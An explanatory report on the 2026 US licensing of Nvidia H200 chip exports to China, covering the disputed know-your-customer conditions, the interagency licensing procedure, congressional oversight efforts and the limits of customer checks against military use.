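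There is better evidence that officials considered going beyond the rule on quantity. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported on March 2, citing unnamed people, that officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, with comparable AMD chips counting toward it. The January rule limits total exports to China and Macau but sets no limit per buyer. Records released by the House committee show that BIS approved exactly 75,000 chips for Alibaba, which suggests that it adopted the cap. But it approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice the reported limit. BIS may have counted some Tencent companies as separate buyers, or it may never have applied the cap uniformly.

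The terms Nvidia disclosed in late February for its first license were less unusual. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) mentions an inspection in the United States and a 25% tariff. The January rule already required US testing, and the president's proclamation imposed the tariff.

It is also possible that the drafted KYC requirement was no stricter than the rule. Since Nvidia could apply first and certify later, it may not yet have accepted the published duties when it received the draft. Even a condition that repeated them verbatim would have added to its legal risk, because breaking a condition violates the license itself, regardless of what Nvidia had certified beforehand. But if Nvidia objected only to the requirement "as now drafted", it was probably objecting to something the draft had added rather than to the January rule's own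 duties, since new wording in one license would not have released Nvidia from those duties.

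## Why did Nvidia not accept the terms?

Nvidia's main public explanation is a statement that a spokesperson gave Reuters for a February 4 story. In it, Nvidia objected that it could not answer for its customers and that impractical terms would send them to other suppliers. Lawyers and policy researchers described further problems with the January rule, but it is unclear whether those problems influenced Nvidia.

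### What Nvidia told Reuters

Nvidia presented itself as an intermediary between the US government and the Chinese customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," its spokesperson said. The spokesperson called KYC important but "not the issue", and said American companies could make sales only if the conditions were "commercially practical", "else the market will continue to move to foreign alternatives".

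The claim that Nvidia was an intermediary is more accurate about the business than about the legal procedure. As the license applicant, Nvidia could accept or reject the draft terms, but accepting them would have achieved little unless ByteDance was willing to screen its users and hand over their names.

Freifeld's unnamed source listed KYC among the conditions Nvidia had not accepted. That fits Nvidia's statement if the company supported customer checks in principle and objected only to the draft's wording. It also fits if another condition mattered more to Nvidia, or if Nvidia was still waiting for ByteDance's answer and did not itself object to the draft.

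The accounts conflict only if Nvidia meant that the KYC wording did not contribute to the delay. Nvidia had a reason to downplay the wording's role, because few companies would want Congress to see them resisting a check aimed at China's military. The source's motives are unknown. In its statement, Nvidia did not deny the main point, that it had not accepted the terms.

### Checks that only the buyer can make

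Nvidia's argument that it depended on its customers has a practical basis. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that cloud providers already meter each customer's usage for billing and can cut off access in real time. ByteDance would therefore know who was renting its H200s and could stop them, but Nvidia could do neither. Nvidia has software that can detect which country a chip is operating in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Even if it worked on H200s, it would not distinguish between renters in China.

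Still, a seller can write duties into its contract with the buyer and refuse further deliveries if the buyer breaks them. Nvidia's position between the government and ByteDance explains why it could not agree immediately, but it is a weaker reason for asking the government to relax the checks.

Nvidia may also have objected to certifying conduct it could not see. This is an inference from the rule, since the spokesperson did not raise it, but export lawyers noticed the problem. ArentFox Schiff expected BIS to grant licenses "at least for any exporters with the courage and wherewithal to apply". Exporters would need the wherewithal to gather the data and, presumably, the courage to sign the certifications, especially the one about future remote access.

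Tang and Tran warn that someone could redirect the chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. They conclude that the new requirements are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. They are describing the difficulty for the US government, which has intelligence agencies to help it, so Nvidia could hardly expect to do better.

### Why Chinese customers might refuse

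ByteDance's own customers could also have been an obstacle, though this too is inference, since neither Nvidia's statement nor Freifeld's source mentioned it. BIS, the agency that decides which foreign firms go on the Entity List, would receive the name of any company that rents H200s from Volcano Engine. Even a business with no military work might prefer a cloud provider that does not share its customers' names with the US government.

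Beijing had its own reasons to dislike the list of Volcano Engine's intended users. It would show American officials which Chinese organizations wanted advanced computing power, including those that had done nothing wrong. Tang and Tran write that tighter KYC conditions increase a country's counterintelligence concerns and can encourage it to rely on domestic computing.

Chinese law might also have prevented ByteDance from supplying the names. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The ban might not cover a customer list sent to Nvidia for a license application, but BIS enforces export law as well as issuing licenses, so a cautious lawyer at ByteDance would probably have asked for approval first. Beijing could then have stopped the sale by refusing approval,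 though it could also have done so by blocking the imports.

This obstacle cannot have been insurmountable, because by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Either ByteDance disclosed its intended users, or it planned to keep the chips for itself, or the government accepted less than the published rule required.

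The two governments may have imposed terms that no buyer could meet. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* describes a US condition that buyers use the chips only within China, and a Chinese order to use them only abroad. The US condition is plausible because the January rule opened sales only to users in China and Macau. If Blockport is right, Nvidia could have accepted this condition and still been unable to sell any chips. However, the condition concerns the chips' location, and there is no sign that it was part of the February dispute.

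### Would strict terms have helped Huawei?

The "foreign alternatives" in Nvidia's statement were mainly Chinese chips, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. Nvidia predicted that Chinese companies would buy these instead if the terms were too burdensome.

They could not have done so in large numbers in 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would allow Chinese buyers just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Chinese output would therefore have been below 500,000. Alibaba and ByteDance alone were reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). Those two orders would have equaled at least four-fifths of the domestic supply. (For ByteDance, the figure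 is ten times the purchase that the Financial Times had reported in December.)

The H200 was also generally better than Chinese alternatives. Tang and Tran give it the advantage in software, in linking many chips together and in performance per watt, though they add that the gap narrows when engineers tune a system closely to Chinese hardware. Huang called Chinese demand "very high" at a trade show in January (*Nvidia says H200 demand in China is 'very high'*, 2026), only weeks before Nvidia warned that the market was moving elsewhere.

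Some American politicians thought Chinese supply was weaker still. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in December 2025 that Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, had apparently been made in Taiwan and South Korea. He cited nearly three million chips that TSMC had produced for a Huawei shell company. With that source closed, he doubted that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all" (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). Moolenaar was arguing against H200 sales, so he had an interest in making Huawei look weak. But Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, gave a similar assessment seven months later, telling the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap in the near term (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026).

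Nvidia nevertheless lost the market. In May, Huang told CNBC that the company had conceded China to local firms and that Huawei was doing well, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). By August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described domestically made chips as having cornered the market. If Nvidia sells almost nothing in China, domestic suppliers can take most of the sales even when they make too few chips to meet demand.

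It is much less clear that American terms caused the loss. Nvidia itself said the market would "continue" to move, and Beijing was discouraging the use of American technology before anyone drafted the KYC requirement. Jon Peddie Research reports Chinese guidance that newly funded data centers should use only domestic chips. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing sometimes let companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones. Washington then approved sales to about ten companies, but none of the chips had arrived by mid-May because Beijing had told the industry to wait. Lighter KYC duties would not have removed any of these obstacles.

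Not every buyer put off by the terms would have gone to Huawei. ByteDance, for example, could have leased more data centers abroad, and Nvidia would still have sold the chips to the owners of those data centers.

Some critics of the sales thought generous terms would also help Huawei, only later. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in July that H200s would relieve the pressure on Chinese companies and so give China time to complete its move to domestic chips. Tang and Tran also expect the imports to serve as a temporary bridge, but they partly support Nvidia's argument. They write that each added layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American firms still have influence over China's AI industry. The competition argument is strongest as the limited claim that strict terms might have hastened a shift Beijing was already pursuing, though they probably did not start it.

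### The case for making Nvidia accept

Supporters of the conditions could answer that Nvidia had no right to the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had kept the presumption of denial for exporters who would not make the certifications. On this view, the checks were a condition of an exception, and a company that objected to them could choose not to sell. Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy in these terms, saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

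The US government also had a security reason to set strict terms. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. But they all warned that wider access to advanced American chips could greatly help Beijing's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). If China was behind partly because it lacked chips, the United States could accept losing some sales.

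Nvidia and its critics judged the terms against different baselines. In Nvidia's view, Trump had already decided to allow the sales, so conditions that no customer would accept amounted to reversing his decision. For critics who regarded denial as the norm, losing the sale merely restored the situation of November 2025. Their view answers the complaint that the terms were hard on Nvidia, but it does not show that a particular KYC clause would keep any chips from China's military. A clause that added burdens without improving security would be a poor one by either baseline.

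### Did Nvidia come to accept the terms?

Nvidia must have accepted some version of the terms, because it later obtained licenses and shipped chips under them. On March 17, Huang told reporters at the company's conference in San Jose, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200", according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He added that Nvidia had received orders and was restarting production, which it had largely wound down to focus on Blackwell. Nvidia probably would not have restarted production if it still considered the conditions unworkable.

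What changed between February and March is not public. The government may have softened the draft, ByteDance and the other buyers may have agreed to comply, or Nvidia may have decided the risk was tolerable. Huang's remarks at the conference, as Tom's Hardware reported them, covered orders and competition but not KYC. He said that Trump wanted Nvidia to compete worldwide and "not concede those markets unnecessarily".

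Huang kept to that theme in April, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A month later, when Nvidia already held the American approvals, he admitted that it had conceded the market. By then the KYC wording could not have been the main thing keeping the H200 out of China. Nvidia also did not blame the conditions when it stopped the shipments in November. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

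### AMD's position

Nvidia's statement referred to "American industry", and AMD was the other American company most directly affected. The January rule names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200, so AMD had to supply the same certifications to have its applications judged case by case.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed China on an earnings call on February 3, the day before Nvidia's statement. AMD expected $100 million in Chinese revenue that quarter and was not counting on any more because licensing remained uncertain, according to *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Company Is Not Forecasting Any China AI* (Gairola, 2026). In her reported remarks, Su complained at most about unpredictability and did not object to customer checks.

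AMD had also agreed to the earlier 15% fee in August 2025, as had Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). In December, Su said AMD was ready to pay it on the MI308, a weaker chip (investingLive, 2025). But a company could easily accept a fee, which is a known cost, and still resist certifying other people's conduct, because the risk of doing so is hard to estimate.

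EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licenses for AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. AMD therefore presumably made the required certifications or promised to. It may have found them acceptable or bargained in private. It could also have left the public argument to Nvidia, which had far more Chinese business at stake, and hoped for similar terms.

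## Who sets the terms of an export license, and can the seller bargain?

The Commerce Department issues the license, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments can each ask for conditions, and a disagreement among them can go as high as the president. Nvidia could propose changes to the terms, but it had no vote and no right to a license, so most of its bargaining power came from Trump's public support for the sale.

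### How an application moves through the government

*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations lays out the licensing procedure. Most of it comes from President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

BIS registers an application by entering it into its licensing system. It then has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, ask for missing information or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which may review any application.

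Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend denying the license or approving it, with or without conditions. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. Under the rules, a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection, so it cannot block a sale by failing to respond.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, listens to the departments but decides alone. A department can appeal the decision to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank decide by majority vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the cabinet secretaries and is chaired by the commerce secretary. It also decides by majority vote, and a department that loses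 there can appeal to the president.

Four departments now vote in the two upper bodies, so the State Department would need the votes of two others to win a majority. The order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later became part of State.

### How State could hold out for stricter terms

A license condition begins as a department's recommendation. If State would approve a sale only with a strict customer check and Commerce would accept a looser one, they disagree about the outcome, and State can escalate the dispute through the same process.

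State has little formal power in that process, since a Commerce appointee makes the first decision and State can be outvoted after that. But it can cause delay and trouble by appealing. The appeals after the chair's decision can take 37 days, and the last two require a letter from the head of the department. Commerce may accept an extra condition rather than have its secretary argue with the secretary of state in front of the president.

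BIS writes the agreed conditions into the license, and the wording determines who is responsible for them. Under Part 750, the exporter is responsible for every term except those "directed toward some other party to the transaction". The exporter must tell that party in writing which conditions apply to it, and the license can require a written acknowledgment. A know-your-customer condition addressed to ByteDance would therefore expose Nvidia to less risk than one addressed to Nvidia.

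Whichever check the condition required, it was worth bargaining over which company had to comply, though no public account identifies the company named in the draft. Even if the condition had applied to ByteDance, Nvidia would still have had to make its own certifications under the January rule. If one of its statements to BIS proved false or misleading, the license would be void from the day BIS issued it.

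### The deadlines in the ByteDance case

The ByteDance application is dated December 9, 2025, in BIS records, the day after Trump announced the sales. If BIS registered it that day, the review was never paused, and everyone used all the time allowed, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Step | Days allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application to the other departments | 9 | December 18 |
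| The departments make their recommendations | 30 | January 17 |
| The Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | January 31 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee | 5 | February 5 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | February 16 |
| A department appeals to the Review Board | 5 | February 21 |
| The Review Board votes | 11 | March 4 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | March 9 |

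The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for settling an application or sending it to the president.

The news reports fit this calendar fairly well. The government reportedly told Nvidia around January 21 that it would approve the license, a few days after the recommendations were due. When the Financial Times wrote on February 3 that State wanted tougher terms, State would have had two days left to appeal a decision by the Operating Committee's chair. But no report mentions the application going before any of the committees, so the match may be a coincidence.

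The clock probably also stopped for a time, because the days an applicant takes to supply more information do not count. The January rule took effect on day 37, so Nvidia applied before it knew what it would have to certify, and BIS would have needed more information from the company.

Delays that the applicant agrees to don't count either, and Part 750 mentions requests to accept proposed conditions in connection with these delays. If the clock stopped on January 21, when Nvidia may have received the draft, and restarted on February 10, the final deadline would have moved 20 days, from March 9 to March 29. As long as Nvidia was willing to keep talking, the 90-day limit put little pressure on either side.

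Two other events can stop the clock on a license review, if officials meet some short deadlines. One is a pre-license check, in which the US government verifies the buyer's identity and reliability. If the Chinese authorities prevented such a check on ByteDance, BIS would take that into account in its decision. The other is a request for Beijing's assurance about how the buyer will use the chips, made when BIS would otherwise have to reject the application. There is no public sign that the US government tried either with ByteDance.

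The application was not slow by past standards. Shepardson reported for Reuters that applications involving China averaged about 77 days in the 2022 budget year, compared with about 40 for all applications. On February 3, ByteDance's application was on day 56. If the government had exceeded the time limit, Nvidia could not have sued under the executive order, because the order states that it creates no right to judicial review.

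### What Nvidia could do about the terms

Nvidia could have accepted the draft and decided later whether to ship. A license permits exports without requiring them, and it normally lasts four years. If ByteDance then refused to cooperate with the checks, Nvidia could have left the license unused. Accepting still carried a risk, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. BIS could also use that power to withdraw any concession Nvidia won in negotiations.

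Nvidia could also propose changes, and apparently did. If the departments had taken their disagreement to the first committee, Nvidia could have made its case in person at an open session, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* confirms. Part 750 mentions no such opportunity at the higher levels.

The application could easily have lapsed. BIS can return an application without action if it cannot get what it needs to process it, and any later filing counts as a new application with a new review period. Denials and returns together made up about 30% of China cases in fiscal year 2022.

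An appeal would have been a poor option for Nvidia. Under Part 750, appeals follow denials, and the government was offering to approve the sale. Nvidia would first have had to refuse the terms and wait for a letter from BIS stating its intent to deny the license. BIS must explain in the letter what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply, and unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day. Nvidia would then have had another 45 days to appeal to Kessler, the head of BIS.

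The seller can bargain, but only the government can issue the license, so if the talks fail there is no sale. Nvidia's best argument was that failure would also embarrass the administration, which had announced the sales and expected 25% of the proceeds.

### What Lutnick's statement changed

Lutnick's answer to a senator that Nvidia "must live with" the terms had no legal effect, because Commerce can bind an exporter only through a regulation or a license.

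The signal carried some weight because Lutnick appoints the chair who makes the first decision in a dispute and himself chairs the board of cabinet secretaries. Nvidia could infer from it that the department with the most control over its license did not plan to reopen the terms.

His remark that Commerce had worked out the terms with State probably mattered more than the phrase that made headlines. While the two departments disagreed, Nvidia could hope that Commerce would resist State's demands. Once they agreed, the company would have to persuade both or appeal directly to Trump.

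### How Trump's approval limited State

The president decides the final appeal, and Trump had announced his position on the H200 before Nvidia applied. Lutnick had said beforehand that the decision was Trump's to make, according to TechCrunch's *Department of Commerce may approve Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. When BIS issued the January rule, its press release presented the rule as following from Trump's announcement.

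State therefore had little chance of stopping the sales, since in a final appeal it would have had to ask Trump to reverse himself in public. It had more room to push for strict conditions, because Trump had promised the chips only to "approved customers" and had not explained how the government would choose or check them. State could argue that a strict KYC clause carried out the president's decision. But if the terms were so strict that no buyer would accept them, Nvidia could complain to Trump that State was blocking a sale he had approved.

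### The letters from Congress

Members of Congress had no role in the licensing procedure, but several tried to get one. On December 12, 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and six other senators sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked how he would keep restricted users away from the chips and whether he would license sales to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They also asked whether the departments had reviewed the H200 decision before Trump made it, and what position each had taken. The senators suspected that Nvidia's lobbying had influenced the decision more than any review, citing Huang's personal appeals and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

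Moolenaar sent Lutnick his letter doubting Huawei's chip production the same day. The letter, from the House Select Committee on China, is much friendlier to Trump, but in it Moolenaar also questions the basis for the decision. He cited press reports that a Huawei system matching one of Nvidia's best had impressed White House officials, and objected that Huawei's system used more than five times as many chips. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by January 15, which turned out to be the day the January rule took effect.

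These letters were requests, but on December 22, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a legal demand. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to provide licensing information if the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks for it. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025), this includes applications, approvals and conditions. Warren and Meeks set a deadline of January 12 and called for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license.

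A demand of this kind can reveal a license's terms but not change them, and it depends on the department's cooperation. Even after Congress received the confidential list of H200 applications, Warren used the power again in July, this time over the administration's enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026).

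### The AI OVERWATCH Act

House Foreign Affairs Chairman Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19 to give Congress the power to stop a chip sale. The bill would require BIS to notify Congress before licensing chips at least as capable as the H20 for China and other adversaries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to object. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales.

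Mast's committee approved the bill 42-2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had endorsed a post claiming that the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s but that he himself advised against it. Meeks preferred an outright ban on H200 sales but voted for the bill because it would delay them and allow a review.

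Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, argued that the bill would make Congress a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator". He worried about delays to chip production and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process. That would save time, but lawmakers would see an application before the departments had set the license conditions, so they couldn't judge a KYC clause.

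In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) proposed adding a detailed version to the annual defense bill. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license with "any and all license conditions". It would also have to certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable" ways to ensure that the buyer did not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and explain how the conditions helped ensure this. The January rule relies on Nvidia's certification, whereas the amendment would also have required a certification about ByteDance from the government, by a stricter standard.

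If this version had been law in January and BIS had sent Congress the ByteDance terms on January 21, it could not have issued the license before February 20. Congress could have stopped the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the resolution could have specified only the chips, their quantity and the buyer, so lawmakers could not have rewritten the KYC condition. Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. Because the president had personally approved the sale, the 30-day wait would mostly have given critics time to examine the terms and apply political pressure.

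Besides providing for review, Mast's text would have canceled existing licenses for the chips it covered and barred new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing denounced the act and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

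Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to enter the final defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026). The version Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, which would include the H200. Faisal does not mention the clause canceling existing licenses. The act was not yet law as of December 5, 2026. Congress passes a defense bill every year, but in 2025 negotiators removed a chip provision that Nvidia opposed.

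## Could customer checks keep the chips from China's military?

Customer checks could probably stop a military unit from renting the H200s under its own name. They were much less likely to catch one that used another company as cover, and they could not prevent the army from benefiting from commercial AI models. Evidence that emerged in November 2026 also suggests that the US government's screening missed fairly obvious warning signs.

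### The case for the checks

A know-your-customer condition makes someone answerable for who uses the chips. Nvidia has to vouch for ByteDance's users, and ByteDance has to provide names that officials can compare with later intelligence. If an army unit were found using the chips, the government could punish a false statement about the users without proving that the unit had benefited.

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the licenses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. According to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), he said that BIS had screened the buyers for security risks, refused some orders and required buyers to accept inspections. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying of the shipments so far, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial." Small shipments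 limit the damage if a check fails, but they don't show that the checks work, and his argument would weaken as deliveries grew.

BIS seems to have been selective, since it approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to send. That could reflect limits on volume as much as doubts about particular buyers.

Mast, the committee's chairman, defended the rule in January. When Democrats attacked it at a hearing, he replied that BIS would approve no chips for a military end user and pointed to "very specific controls" on remote access, Nextgov reported. Mast later saw records of how BIS applied the rule. By December he was accusing Kessler of having "outsourced" his oversight duties to Nvidia, according to *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

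Even simple checks can catch a customer that makes no effort to hide. Tom's Hardware describes research that found institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) requesting Nvidia chips in public procurement documents after the US controls of 2022. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100 chips to run the password-cracking program hashcat. A cloud provider that searched public tenders could have identified such a customer. But once the unit knew that providers were checking, it would have had a reason to use an intermediary.

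The condition also gave ByteDance a reason to comply, because its chips were arriving in batches and the US government could stop the next batch. A buyer has this incentive only while it expects more chips.

### Military-civil fusion

Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to direct it. The aim is to remove barriers between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Under the policy, the PLA buys from private technology firms as well as state arms makers, and universities are encouraged to share research with the defense industry. This makes it hard to tell from abroad which Chinese companies supply the military and which do not.

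The state can also compel a company to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. If the authorities ordered ByteDance to give a military laboratory time on its H200s, the company could hardly refuse by citing a promise to Nvidia, and the authorities could forbid it from telling anyone about the order.

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued in a letter to Lutnick that selling the chips to "any companies in China" was a serious risk because the Communist Party and the PLA exert control over private firms (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House committee in January that the ban on military use "would be very, very difficult, if not impossible,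 to enforce".

Coons's argument is a case against selling to anyone in China, since no KYC clause could change who governs the country. A supporter of the sales could accept that Beijing has the power to take the chips but doubt that it would bother. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, came close to this position at a House Science Committee hearing in January. When Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised nuclear weapon design and military logistics, Kratsios replied, "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these," according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. If he was right, the PLA had little reason to risk ByteDance's future supply by demanding its H200s.

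His answer is more convincing for jobs that need a modest amount of computing than for training and running large AI models, where the number of chips matters a great deal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the January rule would allow about 890,000 H200s and similar chips into China. According to the institute's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, that many would give the country over 250% more total processing power in 2026 than it would otherwise have had. The PLA may already have had some suitable chips, but China would have more to spare for it with more than three times as much computing power.

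### A buyer that polices its own users

ByteDance earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away. Banks face the same conflict of interest when they check their clients, but regulators can examine their files and fine them for careless checks. The US government has no such authority over ByteDance's files in Beijing. IAPS concludes that US exporters cannot guarantee that Chinese cloud companies carry out know-your-customer checks at all.

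The US government could threaten to put ByteDance on the Entity List, which would cut the company off from many American goods and much American software. But as of July 2026, BIS had added no Chinese companies to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. Reuters also reported that Commerce had held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler told the committee that enforcing the existing list was important.

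The pause weakened the customer checks in two ways. ByteDance had less reason to fear being listed itself, and it could comply with a name check while serving a company that American officials already considered dangerous. The rule's separate ban on military end users would still apply to that company, but ByteDance would have to recognize it as a military end user without the list.

Testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, showed that the buyers also had input on the conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes what he told the committee on December 2. Around early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their positions into one and, at Kessler's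 request, presented it on a call with the departments reviewing the sales.

This account helps explain Nvidia's statement in February that it could not accept or reject conditions on its own. The company was evidently collecting its customers' objections at about that time, so some of the resistance that news reports attributed to Nvidia may have come from ByteDance.

The committee's Republican majority, which wrote the summary, claimed in the heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes further than the testimony, because proposing an edit is different from having it accepted, and no public document shows which edits the government adopted. Consulting the buyers made some sense, since a condition that ByteDance could not carry out would have been useless. But a company that is told in advance how officials plan to check on it, and can suggest changes,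 has a chance to get the most awkward checks removed. The government would have needed its own view of which checks were essential, and Mast accuses Kessler of outsourcing too much of that judgment to Nvidia.

### What an inspector could see

Customers who rent an H200 use it remotely. They send data and instructions and download the results, while the chip stays in its rack. Someone watching the building couldn't tell whether a games company or a missile designer was using the chip.

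ByteDance's own records would show details such as the account's name, who paid and how many hours of computing it used, but far less about what the computing was for. A job that trains a model to recognize objects in aerial photographs looks much the same to the operator whether the customer wants to count crops or tanks. IAPS argues that even if exporters could ensure that Chinese providers screened their users, nobody could feasibly monitor what those users did with the chips.

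Customer records could still help when officials have a lead from elsewhere. If an intelligence agency learned that a military institute had trained a model in a certain month, billing records might help show where. But this would work only if the institute appeared in the records under a name that officials could connect to it, and if ByteDance handed over accurate files.

Inspections could partly make up for this. The January rule gives American officials no right to enter a Chinese data center, so the inspections Kessler described in July suggest that the licenses went further than the rule. FDD notes that Kessler did not say whether any had taken place.

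BIS cannot inspect ByteDance on its own, because under a 2004 understanding China's commerce ministry arranges and takes part in visits by American export inspectors. An inspector could count the H200s and compare their serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping records. This would reveal missing chips, but not who had logged in to use them. With advance notice, ByteDance could also prepare for the visit.

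BIS's one way to press for access is a policy, adopted in October 2022, of penalizing companies whose governments block inspections. After 60 days without a visit, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. The policy gives Beijing a reason to allow visits, but it depends on the US government's willingness to list Chinese companies, and that willingness had faded by 2026.

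Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, warned at the January hearing that "rules and regulations are only as good as your willingness to enforce them". In July he confronted Kessler over guidance that, as Huizenga read it, let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a license for such chips should report the violation themselves. A company that knowingly bought smuggled chips would be unlikely to do so.

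The Commerce Department responds to such criticism by saying that enforcement has become much tougher. It told Axios that penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. All of those penalties came before the first H200 reached China under the new policy, so they are weak evidence of whether BIS could detect misuse there. The working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the problem BIS started with. It cites news reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China in 2024, and observes that smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to punishment.

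Smuggling also affects how useful the KYC condition is, because the PLA had less need to deceive ByteDance if it could buy smuggled chips. One could argue that legal sales were therefore an improvement, since they at least came with records and a responsible seller. FDD answers that the legal chips supplement the smuggled ones, which would mean that legal sales add to China's supply and leave the unchecked route open.

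### How the military gains from commercial models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can benefit from an H200 without using one. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its models, so a military contractor can download them and run them on its own computers. According to IAPS, scholars have found dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Procurement records also show that the military is interested in using AI for command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions, and deepfakes for psychological operations.

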